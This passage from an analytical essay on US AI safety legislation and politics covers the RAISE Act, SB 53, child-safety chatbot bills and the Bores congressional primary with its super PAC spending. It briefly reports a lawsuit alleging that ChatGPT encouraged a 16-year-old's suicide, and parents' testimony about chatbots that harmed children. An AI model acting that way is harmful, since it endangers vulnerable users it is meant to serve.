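New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly scaled back after legislators passed it. Its sponsors were Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, and Alex Bores, an Assembly member who later ran for Congress. The version legislators sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

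Hochul signed the bill that December after securing changes that removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine and the revenue threshold match California's, but New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

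Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Illinois adopted the requirement that Wiener had given up ten months earlier, and its audits will begin in 2028, two years before California's would have. An audit demands more of a company than publishing a plan, because someone else checks whether the company is following it, but much less than SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model.

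Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sees standards rising across these laws. In her interview with Qureshi, she argued that each state's success makes the next one easier, because governments are more comfortable following a precedent. Illinois fits that pattern, but California and New York show that precedents can also lower standards. When the Chamber of Commerce attacked the audits in SB 53, its lobbyist pointed out that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act without any. California then dropped its audits, and New York later adopted California's lower fine.

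### A compromise or a first step

Many supporters of SB 53 presented it as a compromise. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who helped create Google Docs, testified that he knew "a good technical compromise" when he saw one. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It added that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop them from cutting back on safety to compete. Anthropic's support showed that at least one company found the bill acceptable. It also gave ammunition to critics who say that Anthropic favours rules that place little burden on it, though a rule that places little burden on any large developer gives Anthropic little advantage.

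The concessions removed the old powers, so it's unfair to say the wording about transparency disguises them. California can't require a developer to be able to shut down its model. Under SB 53, it also can't fine a developer for releasing a model that proves dangerous, provided the developer followed its own plan and told the truth.

Some advocates say openly that they want stronger laws. Revanur told Qureshi that the California and New York laws are "obviously first steps". She conceded that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and said the real gain was "regulatory capacity" in states that could act quickly if Congress did not. She also thinks the failure of SB 1047 helped to make SB 53 possible. An opponent could reasonably conclude that defeating a strong bill only leads to a weaker one and then another attempt at the strong one. That gives companies a reason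 to oppose even mild rules, which is the main drawback of Revanur's candour.

Her candour still makes the rewriting look more honest. Anyone who read SB 53 before voting could see that more regulation might follow, because its findings state that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous. The public draft had also included the audits until shortly before the final vote. At the July hearing, Wiener called his earlier bill, SB 1047, "well constructed" and said he had thought its safety tests reasonable. Legislators who voted for the transparency law, including Irwin, can still vote against audits if someone proposes them in California again.

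Rewriting the bills around transparency would be evasive if advocates told hesitant legislators that transparency was all they wanted but told their supporters something else. Critics suspected this before SB 53 existed. In 2024, From the New World complained that supporters had begun presenting SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism instead of one about slowing AI research. It quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, as writing that people at other organisations agreed with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". The quotation names nobody who worked on either California bill, and Wiener did not promise at the July hearing that SB 53 would be the last word.

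Revanur gave her interview eight months after Newsom signed SB 53, when speaking openly about the next step could no longer lose the bill any votes. An advocate can avoid the suspicion by being just as open at the hearing and saying, "We would also like independent audits. This bill doesn't require them, and you would have to pass another bill to get them."

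## Putting child safety first in AI bills

Advocates can also lead with harm to children, a danger that few people call speculative. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation. Legislators who think AI catastrophe is science fiction can meet Adam's parents, and politicians of both parties want to prevent more such deaths.

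Putting child safety first answers the charge that advocates exaggerate their fears only if the bill is about children. A teenager's death is not evidence that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, so an advocate who cites it to defend a bill on catastrophic risk has changed the subject.

### Where the bills came from

Some child-safety bills owe nothing to AI safety groups, some have their support, and a few combine child protection with rules on frontier AI.

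| Measure | Who was behind it | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | State senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat | Chatbot operators need a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Newsom signed it in October 2025 |
| AB 1064 (California) | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, with Common Sense Media as sponsor | No companion chatbots for children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, talk about sex with them or do other listed harm | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
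| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | No AI companions for minors, disclosure that chatbots aren't human, and criminal penalties for companies | Passed committee in April 2026 and went to the full Senate |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (California ballot measure) | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Age checks, parental controls, and bans on emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children | The legislature passed SB 1119 before any public vote |
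| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California) | Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, with support from Encode and children's groups | Risk assessments, independent audits, time limits and alerts to parents | Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 |
| HB 286 (Utah) | Doug Fiefia, a Republican, with support from Encode and the Secure AI Project | Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan and a child protection plan, and report incidents | Died in March 2026 |

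Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, was advising parents about films and games long before chatbots existed. It worked with Encode against federal preemption in 2025, but its interest in children didn't come from AI safety. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that the bill's first version would have put AI models through a safety audit. Bauer-Kahan narrowed it to companion chatbots, and supporters said she did so because the state was short of money.

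Newsom still thought the bill was too broad. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he called the conversations it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that it might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. The industry had made the same argument, saying that no one could guarantee that a general-purpose model would never produce a harmful answer. Newsom signed the milder SB 243 and promised to work on another bill the next year.

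No outside group formally sponsored that bill, SB 1119, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Encode, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed the version before the committee in April. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it as too weak because it didn't ban chatbots from emotionally manipulating children into coming back. A children's group was therefore asking for more than an AI safety group was, which counts against the view that AI safety groups are always the extremists. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* records, and one of its nine authors was a Republican.

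SB 1119 also suggests that legislators are readier to accept audits when a bill is framed around child safety. In 2025, after the California Chamber of Commerce objected, Wiener dropped SB 53's requirement that developers hire independent auditors to look for weapons risks. The Chamber opposed SB 1119 too, but that bill kept its audits, so California will require developers to hire auditors to look for risks to children. The comparison isn't perfect, since a year had passed and OpenAI supported the final bill.

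### Parents at the hearings

Bereaved parents gave these bills much of their force. ArcaMax reported that one of Adam's parents came to Sacramento in April 2026 to support SB 1119 and an identical Assembly bill. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), Bauer-Kahan said Adam's case was "not an edge case" but "a warning", and Wicks said she had heard "so many devastating stories" from parents.

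*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that parents also attended the Senate Judiciary Committee's 22–0 vote for the bill. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* gives the families much of the credit and quotes Hawley saying the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The bill has seventeen cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Covington. Few other AI bills have united senators as far apart politically as Hawley and Blumenthal.

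Grieving parents who testify are nearly immune to the "effective altruist" label, because applying it to them would be absurd and cruel. They also don't need computer science credentials, since they are describing what happened in their own homes.

Their testimony hasn't always been enough to pass a bill. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 even though its supporters cited the deaths of Adam and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. In Utah, HB 438, which covered only companion chatbots, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. A parent's story makes it hard for politicians to oppose a bill's aim, but they can still object to its wording. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad.

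### The exception in preemption proposals

When politicians have tried to override state AI laws, they have often made an exception for child safety. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn included one in their short-lived compromise of June 2025. Trump's executive order that December "hinted at an exemption" for such laws, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). ArcaMax reported in April that the federal government had signalled it wouldn't challenge states that regulate AI in the name of child safety.

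The exception for children is easy to understand, since few members of Congress want to tell a bereaved mother that her state may not act. But it would not protect SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks. If Congress passed a preemption law with this exception, California could keep Adam's Law and lose SB 53. Parents' groups would also have less reason to keep fighting preemption, and AI safety groups would lose some of their most persuasive allies.

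Utah's HB 286 combined child protection with frontier AI rules, but that didn't bring the whole bill under the exception. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo doesn't identify which part was the problem or mention effective altruism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as a sign that the administration was beginning to intervene in the states. PYMNTS reported that the bill had passed its committee unanimously, but it died without a floor vote when the session ended in March.

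By June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for a federal package that included child safety legislation, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The package consisted of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people against AI imitations of their voice and likeness. The offer seems almost designed for the parents and musicians in the coalition against preemption, and it contained nothing for groups worried about catastrophic risk.

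In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, that conflicted with a package the House had already passed, so even the parents couldn't be sure what they would get. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Congress may yet set frontier rules itself. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models would go well beyond anything in SB 53. If negotiators kept it, AI safety groups might accept the loss of the state laws, while children's groups would be left unsure whether their exception had survived.

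### The charge that children are cover

The Dossier makes the fullest version of the charge in its article on the "AI safety racket", which accuses activists of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states. The article focuses on HB 286 and argues that the bill's child-safety language was "window dressing" on rules for large AI companies that people connected to effective altruism had copied from SB 53.

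Some of its evidence is good. Nick Beckstead, chief executive of the Secure AI Project, which lobbied for the bill, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The group hired as a lobbyist Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House, and commissioned a poll in which 91% of Republicans supported the bill. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the statement on superintelligence, flew in to testify. He had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2017, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, has sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement. A legislator would want to know all this, along with Encode's donation to Fiefia's campaign.

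Other parts of the Dossier are weaker. It notes that Dustin Moskovitz reportedly has no children and asks whether he really loves children, which has no bearing on the bill. It also traces Encode's money to Moskovitz through the Future of Life Institute, though the institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin. Hiring a former Speaker to lobby his old colleagues is common practice for companies in state capitals.

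The Dossier's article on Humans First makes the charge more generally, calling "safety" the "most elastic word in Washington", able to mean child protection one moment and censorship the next. The complaint about the word has some merit, since a "safety plan" can deal with suicide, cyberattacks or both. But a bill includes definitions that anyone can read.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a more practical objection for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of "moral panic". She thinks many of them copy age checks and bans that haven't worked on social media, and she would prefer transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her objection doesn't depend on whether effective altruists support child-safety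 bills.

### Taking Utah's bill apart

One way to test The Dossier's accusation is to consider each half of HB 286 on its own. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) required developers to publish "public safety and child protection plans" and summaries of their risk assessments, and protected whistleblowers. According to an AI-generated summary that Better Utah posted before its staff had reviewed it, the public safety plans dealt with catastrophes such as weapons attacks and major cyberattacks. The child protection plans were for large developers whose chatbots minors were likely to use.

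Without the child protection plans, the bill would have looked much like California's SB 53. Large developers would still have had to explain how they handled catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and their employees could still have reported problems safely. SB 53 works without a child protection plan, so these provisions can too.

Without its catastrophic-risk half, the bill would have required a few of the richest AI companies to post a child protection plan on their websites. Such plans are worth having, and the requirement would have covered ChatGPT, the chatbot in Adam's case. But the bill's duties applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that train models with huge amounts of computing power. That threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks, which are most likely to come from the most powerful models, but much less sense for protecting children,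 who can form an attachment to a chatbot from a small company. Character.AI, which Sewell's mother sued, would almost certainly have fallen below it. A legislator who cared only about children would have done better to vote for HB 438.

The Dossier is right that HB 286 was mainly a frontier AI bill, but wrong to call the child protection plans mere decoration. The bill would have required companies to write these plans, and SB 53 has no similar requirement.

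Both the bill's text and a prominent defence of it made clear that it was not only about children. Its short title was the AI Transparency Act, and its opening description mentions frontier models and whistleblowers before children. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a conservative defence of the bill in the Washington Examiner, also described it in terms of transparency, safety planning, incident reports and whistleblowers.

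The public campaign emphasized child safety, though it was the smaller part of the bill. Parents testified about chatbots that had groomed or harmed their children. The Dossier, a hostile outlet, says Encode presented opposition to the bill as an "attack on children". After the White House intervened, parents wrote an open letter, quoted by News From The States, in which they called the bill "the bare minimum" and said officials in Washington were unwilling to "sit with the families paying the price". An advocate named DeSerio told Deseret News (2026) that no parent in America could "outsmart an algorithm". These are good arguments for the child safety provisions, but a voter who heard only them wouldn't have learned that the bill also dealt with weapons and cyberattacks.

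This omission, though not a lie, makes the charge that child safety is a cover believable. The supporters could have fixed this by saying at the hearing, "This bill makes the biggest AI companies publish two plans, one on protecting children and one on preventing catastrophes, and we want both." The same applies in Nebraska, where Encode and the Secure AI Project registered to lobby on LB 1083, a bill The Dossier describes as nearly identical.

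### Caring about both

Advocates usually answer the charge by saying that the harms are real and that a person can worry about both a suicidal teenager and a biological weapon. This is a good reply, because Common Sense Media and Hawley would want rules for chatbots even if AI safety groups had never existed, and a bill protects children just as well when one of its supporters has a second reason for liking it.

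The two concerns also overlap in practice. Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, compared testing an AI model to testing a child's car seat, and told Transformer that such tests could catch wider dangers too. A company that can't stop its model from encouraging a teenager to hurt himself has trouble controlling it. Whether audits for one danger would help with the other depends on what the auditors look for. For example, an auditor checking SB 1119's time limits and parental controls will learn little about whether a model can help make a virus.

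Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gave Transformer a reason other than disguise for putting both subjects in one law. He worried that separate laws for separate risks would leave a patchwork, and wanted federal rules on transparency and auditing that treated harm to children as one risk among several.

Some advocates have openly described child safety as an opportunity. In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht urged policymakers to use the attention that followed Adam's death to pursue broader rules on frontier AI. He argued that narrow fixes would fail because children get around age checks, and that companies could blame the child or the parents when something went wrong. He wanted a wider debate about how persuasive machines affect people, and wrote that "if child safety gets us there, I'll be happy to take it." Transformer, whose main funder is Moskovitz's grant-maker, argued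 that popular measures for children might "lay the groundwork for wider action".

Both passages show that some people value child-safety bills partly for what they might lead to, and a critic can quote them as proof of a plan. But Leicht and Transformer published their reasoning openly. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI was similarly open when she told Woolf that critics of AI had "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms such as those to children and long-term threats to everyone. The charge that child safety is a cover is fair only against someone who shares this reasoning with other advocates and then tells a legislator that the bill is just about children.

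### How AI companies use the same framing

AI companies have also emphasized child safety in their proposals. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064 in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. OpenAI then proposed its own ballot measure on children and chatbots, which "largely reflected existing law", CalMatters (2026) reported. Common Sense Media had a rival measure with new bans. Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail, so a parent voting for OpenAI's version could have helped defeat the stronger one.

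The two sides merged their measures in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the nation's most comprehensive youth AI safety effort. But other child-safety groups said its protections were insufficient, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on 31 August, the day the Assembly passed it. Ann O'Leary wrote the endorsement. She had accused Encode and other groups of dodging questions about their funders, but was now supporting a bill that Encode had backed in April. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) praised the bill's audits and parental controls, and welcomed lawmakers' efforts to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature". The April version would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed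 to keep them, so lawmakers had probably softened that rule.

Three days before the Assembly vote, they also narrowed families' right to sue. Gizmodo relayed a report that Sam Altman had contacted Newsom about the bill. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week, and nobody has shown that Altman caused the change. The final law still lets families hold companies liable in some cases, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

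Google has been doing something similar in other states. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to word child-safety rules to exempt some of their own main products. This is a more serious use of children as cover than anything The Dossier found in Utah, because HB 286's second plan took nothing from children, whereas these exemptions would leave them with less protection.

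## How the replies fared in a New York congressional race

Alex Bores, who had tried several of these replies at once, ran in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores was a state Assembly member and had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The seat, New York's 12th district, covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per head in the country. It is so safely Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress. Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member endorsed by Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump.

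Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules, announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores. The governor had not yet signed Bores's bill, according to *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). The network worked through Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races.

### What each side spent

Super PACs have to report large election spending within a day or two, so their spending can be tracked by date. The table gives running totals for the main super PAC on each side. The February figure comes from Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed with the FEC. The 4 June figures come from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. The 10 June figures come from FEC reports by Think Big and by Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First Action. The final totals come from Transformer's *Think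 Big* and *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, which use FEC data up to 1 December.

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | $1.22m | Not yet involved |
| 4 June | $4.17m | $3.01m |
| 10 June | $6.46m | $3.90m |
| Final total | $8.16m | $15.03m |

Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race on 19 February with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). The PAC reported about three-quarters of its spending after 10 June, in the last two weeks of the campaign. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists television, newspaper and digital ads from that period, and a $3,330 billboard on a truck.

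Bores had other wealthy supporters. By 4 June, You Can Push Back, the super PAC of the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.90 million on him, and another group, Dream NYC, had spent about $580,000. Transformer's *Dream NYC* shows that the Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler gave 72% of what the group had raised by the end of March. Including these two groups, Bores's supporters had spent $5.50 million by early June, compared with Think Big's $4.17 million. After the vote, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the final totals at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

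Bores was the underdog in mid-February, as he said, but by polling day his side had spent more than twice as much as the people attacking him.

### What the advertisements said

Think Big's first ad, in December 2025, cost nearly $120,000 and was about AI policy. It warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This was a hard argument to make in New York, where 84% of respondents in a June 2025 poll had supported the RAISE Act.

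The next ad was hardly about AI. Bores used to work for Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. In the ad, Think Big said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Think Big spent $326,000 on it, almost three times what it had spent on the first, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. By June, Think Big was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests in another ad.

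Nobody appears to have published a full count of the ads by theme. The press described one of these three as being about state AI laws, one about Palantir and ICE, and one about corporate money, without mentioning effective altruism. Bores's campaign complained that the super PAC was mailing people grievances from tech Twitter that they could not be expected to understand, so the effective altruist label may have reached some voters that way.

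Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future, did use the label with reporters. Early in 2026 he accused Bores of writing laws to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". In May he told The Verge that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", investors such as Larsen, "the Effective Altruist community" and "dark money fringe tech groups". *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) printed the statement in full. In later statements to the Associated Press and The New Republic, Leading the Future still mentioned Anthropic and dark money but left out effective altruism.

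A super PAC with millions to spend has every reason to use whatever attack it thinks will lose its target the most votes. Think Big focused on immigration enforcement and corporate money when addressing voters and mentioned effective altruists only to the press. That fits polling that shows few Americans know the movement, though probably more than usual did in such a wealthy district. But the choice shows only what the attackers believed. They may also have thought the name would do little harm among Democrats, who respond to a description of EA more warmly than Republicans do, and they might have chosen differently in a Republican primary.

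### Presenting the attack as retaliation

Bores mainly replied that the industry was punishing him for passing a law. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an article he wrote for The Nation a week before the vote, he argued that every other politician would learn from the result whether anyone could put a check on AI. He told West Side Rag, a neighbourhood news site, that the first ads were really aimed at Governor Hochul, to persuade her not to sign the bill. When she signed it, he said, the group decided to "make an example" of him.

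The record supports most of this. Leading the Future singled him out while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, and observers with no stake in his campaign also thought the group was sending other politicians a message. Molly White, who researches tech money in politics, told NPR this before the vote. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech trade group, told Rogelberg much the same afterwards, and added that Public First Action was signaling that politicians who lead on AI regulation can count on its support.

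Bores went too far when he said that his attackers wanted no regulation at all. The super PAC had accepted the weakened version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed, according to the Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), and it says it wants one national set of rules. Bores answered that he also wanted a national framework and that a group that sincerely wanted one would be backing him. That is a fair debating point, though people can want national rules and still disagree about how strict they should be. He also spoke of $10 million being spent against him, which was the amount Leading the Future had pledged. Think Big ended up spending $8.16 million.

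Calling the attacks retaliation is a good answer to the charge that a candidate is an extremist, because it gives voters another explanation for why so much money is being spent against him, but voters still don't learn from it who is paying for his own ads.

### Pointing to the other side's donors

Bores also attacked the people behind Leading the Future. He said in PoliticsNY's *Campaign Insiders* (2026) that "three of Trump's largest donors" had created the super PAC, and elsewhere named them as Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman. He made a similar reply to the ICE ad, which attacked him for having worked at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a billionaire Trump supporter who co-founded Palantir, reportedly backed the network. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican affiliate and not to Think Big, which City & State called a technical distinction.

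Anyone can check this kind of counter-attack, because super PACs must name their donors. It is also relevant, because if voters should know that effective altruists support one side, they should also know who supports the other. And in a primary where every candidate was promising to fight Trump, it made the size of the attack a reason to vote for Bores. One ad supporting him had a robotic voice introduce itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

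The reply's weakness is that it answers a question about Bores's donors with a fact about someone else's. If Andreessen's money is a reason to distrust an ad, so is Larsen's. The wording would also be useless in a Republican primary, where being backed by a Trump donor is not an embarrassment.

Bores also answered directly about Palantir, saying he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left the company because of its work with ICE. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter, but the super PAC didn't back down, and Vlasto accused Bores of hypocrisy. City & State found that his time at Palantir overlapped with the contract and that the controversy had begun well before he left. His denial was specific, and nothing in that reporting contradicts it, but it left open the question of why he had stayed so long.

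### Questions about his own supporters

Interviewers and rivals asked Bores mostly about Anthropic and crypto money, so he rarely had to answer for effective altruists specifically. He came closest in a long interview in May, The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026).

Ben Smith, one of the journalists, said that spending on Bores's behalf now seemed to exceed the spending against him, and asked how voters should weigh that. Bores talked about Leading the Future and said others had come in "to try to support and equalize". When Smith pointed out that these were people associated with Anthropic, Bores said yes, and added that he had support from employees of almost all the companies. That was true, but it made the tie to Anthropic sound smaller than it was. By early June he had received 21 donations from OpenAI staff, worth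 $57,500, while Anthropic's staff had given $186,000, more than the employees of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta combined.

Bores was more impressive when asked about his beliefs. Smith asked for his "p-doom", the probability someone gives to AI causing an apocalypse. Bores wouldn't give a number, but he agreed that it was at least one percentage point and thought 10%, which he attributed to the median AI researcher, was reasonable. Smith then asked whether he shared the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose recent book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, it will kill everybody. Bores said no, explaining that he had found the book interesting but disagreed with its calculations. He also said he used AI all the time and hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases, such as his mother, who has multiple sclerosis. An opponent could quote the 10% against him, but nobody could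 later accuse him of hiding it, and listeners learned how his opinion differed from a doomer's.

Effective altruists did support Bores. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an appeal on the EA Forum, drew a comment praising his "great EA-minded staff" and his concern for animal welfare. The author later added a note for outsiders saying that he spoke for himself and not for the movement. The appeal also appeared on LessWrong, a forum of the Rationalist movement, where a commenter admired its estimate that $85,000 to $105,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. The commenter then used typical EA reasoning to work out how cheaply that would reduce the risk of human extinction.

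The connection Vlasto described was real, but his word "bought" was wrong, because the legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before Bores entered the race. The supporters on these forums gave to his campaign because he had already done what they wanted. Bores could have said, "Some effective altruists are backing me because of a law I had already passed, and you can look up what they gave." That would have dealt with the label and been easier to defend than a remark about employees at all the companies.

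### How Anthropic's support weakened the contrast

Bores's rivals soon repeated Leading the Future's argument about money but left out effective altruism. At a televised debate on 4 June, Lasher said Bores "only wants to tell you half the story". The other half, he said, was that Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect Bores and a crypto billionaire was spending $3.5 million. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that Schlossberg made a similar claim soon afterwards. According to City & State (2026), Lasher also told the audience that he was the only candidate on the stage "not backed by any of the big AI companies". Bores again faced the most sustained attacks at another debate five days later, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate*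 (2026).

Lasher's wording was imprecise, because Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was not for election spending, but few voters would have cared about the difference. Schlossberg told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

On 4 June, Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" and complained that "Trump disinformation" was coming from inside the party. This was his most evasive reply of the campaign. Lasher's complaint about Anthropic and Larsen was broadly accurate and had not come from Trump. During one commercial break that evening, three of the five ads were about Bores, and two of those supported him, so viewers could see that he had wealthy backers.

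He did better in a statement to the Associated Press, describing the race as "one ideology versus another" and listing teachers, tech workers and progressive activists among his supporters. Brad Carson of Public First Action also denied that the group was merely Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, and called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out". This is a sensible reply to the charge of commercial self-interest, but it almost invites the "effective altruist" label, because the obvious next question is which movement he means, and Public First Action does not name those earlier donors.

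Carson, who ran the biggest outside group supporting Bores, created another difficulty by praising Lasher, Bores's main opponent, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. "He's very good on AI issues too," Carson said. "We win either way." This conflicted with Bores's message to voters that the race would decide whether anyone could regulate AI. Kovacevich thought the group wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

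### The polls and the result

Little public polling is available. In March each side's super PAC gave Transformer a poll, but the two had "starkly different results", according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, so neither is much use. Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026) cites an Emerson College poll released in May that had Lasher on 22%, Bores on 20%, Schlossberg on 11% and Conway on 9%. The remaining 38% were undecided or preferred someone else.

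Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, within a few thousand votes of him, and Schlossberg was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores had.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had carried him close to a seat in Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* also quotes him as saying that the super PAC had said nothing to celebrate Bores's defeat.

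Calvin is right only if Bores really started that low and the attacks raised him more than anything else did. Some evidence supports this. His campaign bought its first ad only on 11 May, at about the time Emerson found him two points behind. Reporters for NPR and the Associated Press also thought the spending had mainly made him better known. But Calvin is an ally, and so is the campaign spokeswoman who credited Leading the Future with making voters care about AI. Bores had help well before May, including nearly $470,000 from Jobs and Democracy PAC by the end of March, as Axios reported. Little-known candidates also tend to rise as a primary approaches and the field thins. The campaign's private polling found that voters given negative information about him were more inclined to support him, but a campaign chooses which of its polls to release.

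Even if Calvin is right, the backlash was against billionaires attacking a man who wanted to regulate them. It is very weak evidence about the "effective altruist" label, which most of those voters probably never heard.

The opposite explanation is that the attacks worked. For that to be true, they must have lost Bores more votes than the publicity gained him, and enough to cover Lasher's lead. Lasher had other advantages that could account for a few thousand votes, including Nadler's endorsement and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win. Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians, although Lasher also sponsored the RAISE Act. If so, its success depends on how those politicians act now. Bores said in May that House leaders had reportedly advised candidates in marginal seats not to talk about AI.

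The money from Anthropic's side may have lost Bores the race, because voters who wanted strict AI rules but disliked AI money could easily switch to Lasher. Bores's rivals evidently thought it was worth attacking him over the money in the opening minutes of a debate. But no published poll measured whether this argument swayed voters, and the same money paid for most of the ads supporting Bores.

AI may also have had little effect on the result. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people across the country about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance. The two leading candidates both supported the RAISE Act, so Manhattan's Democrats could have rejected AI regulation only by voting for a candidate with less support.

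### Wiener, Rutinel and Fiefia

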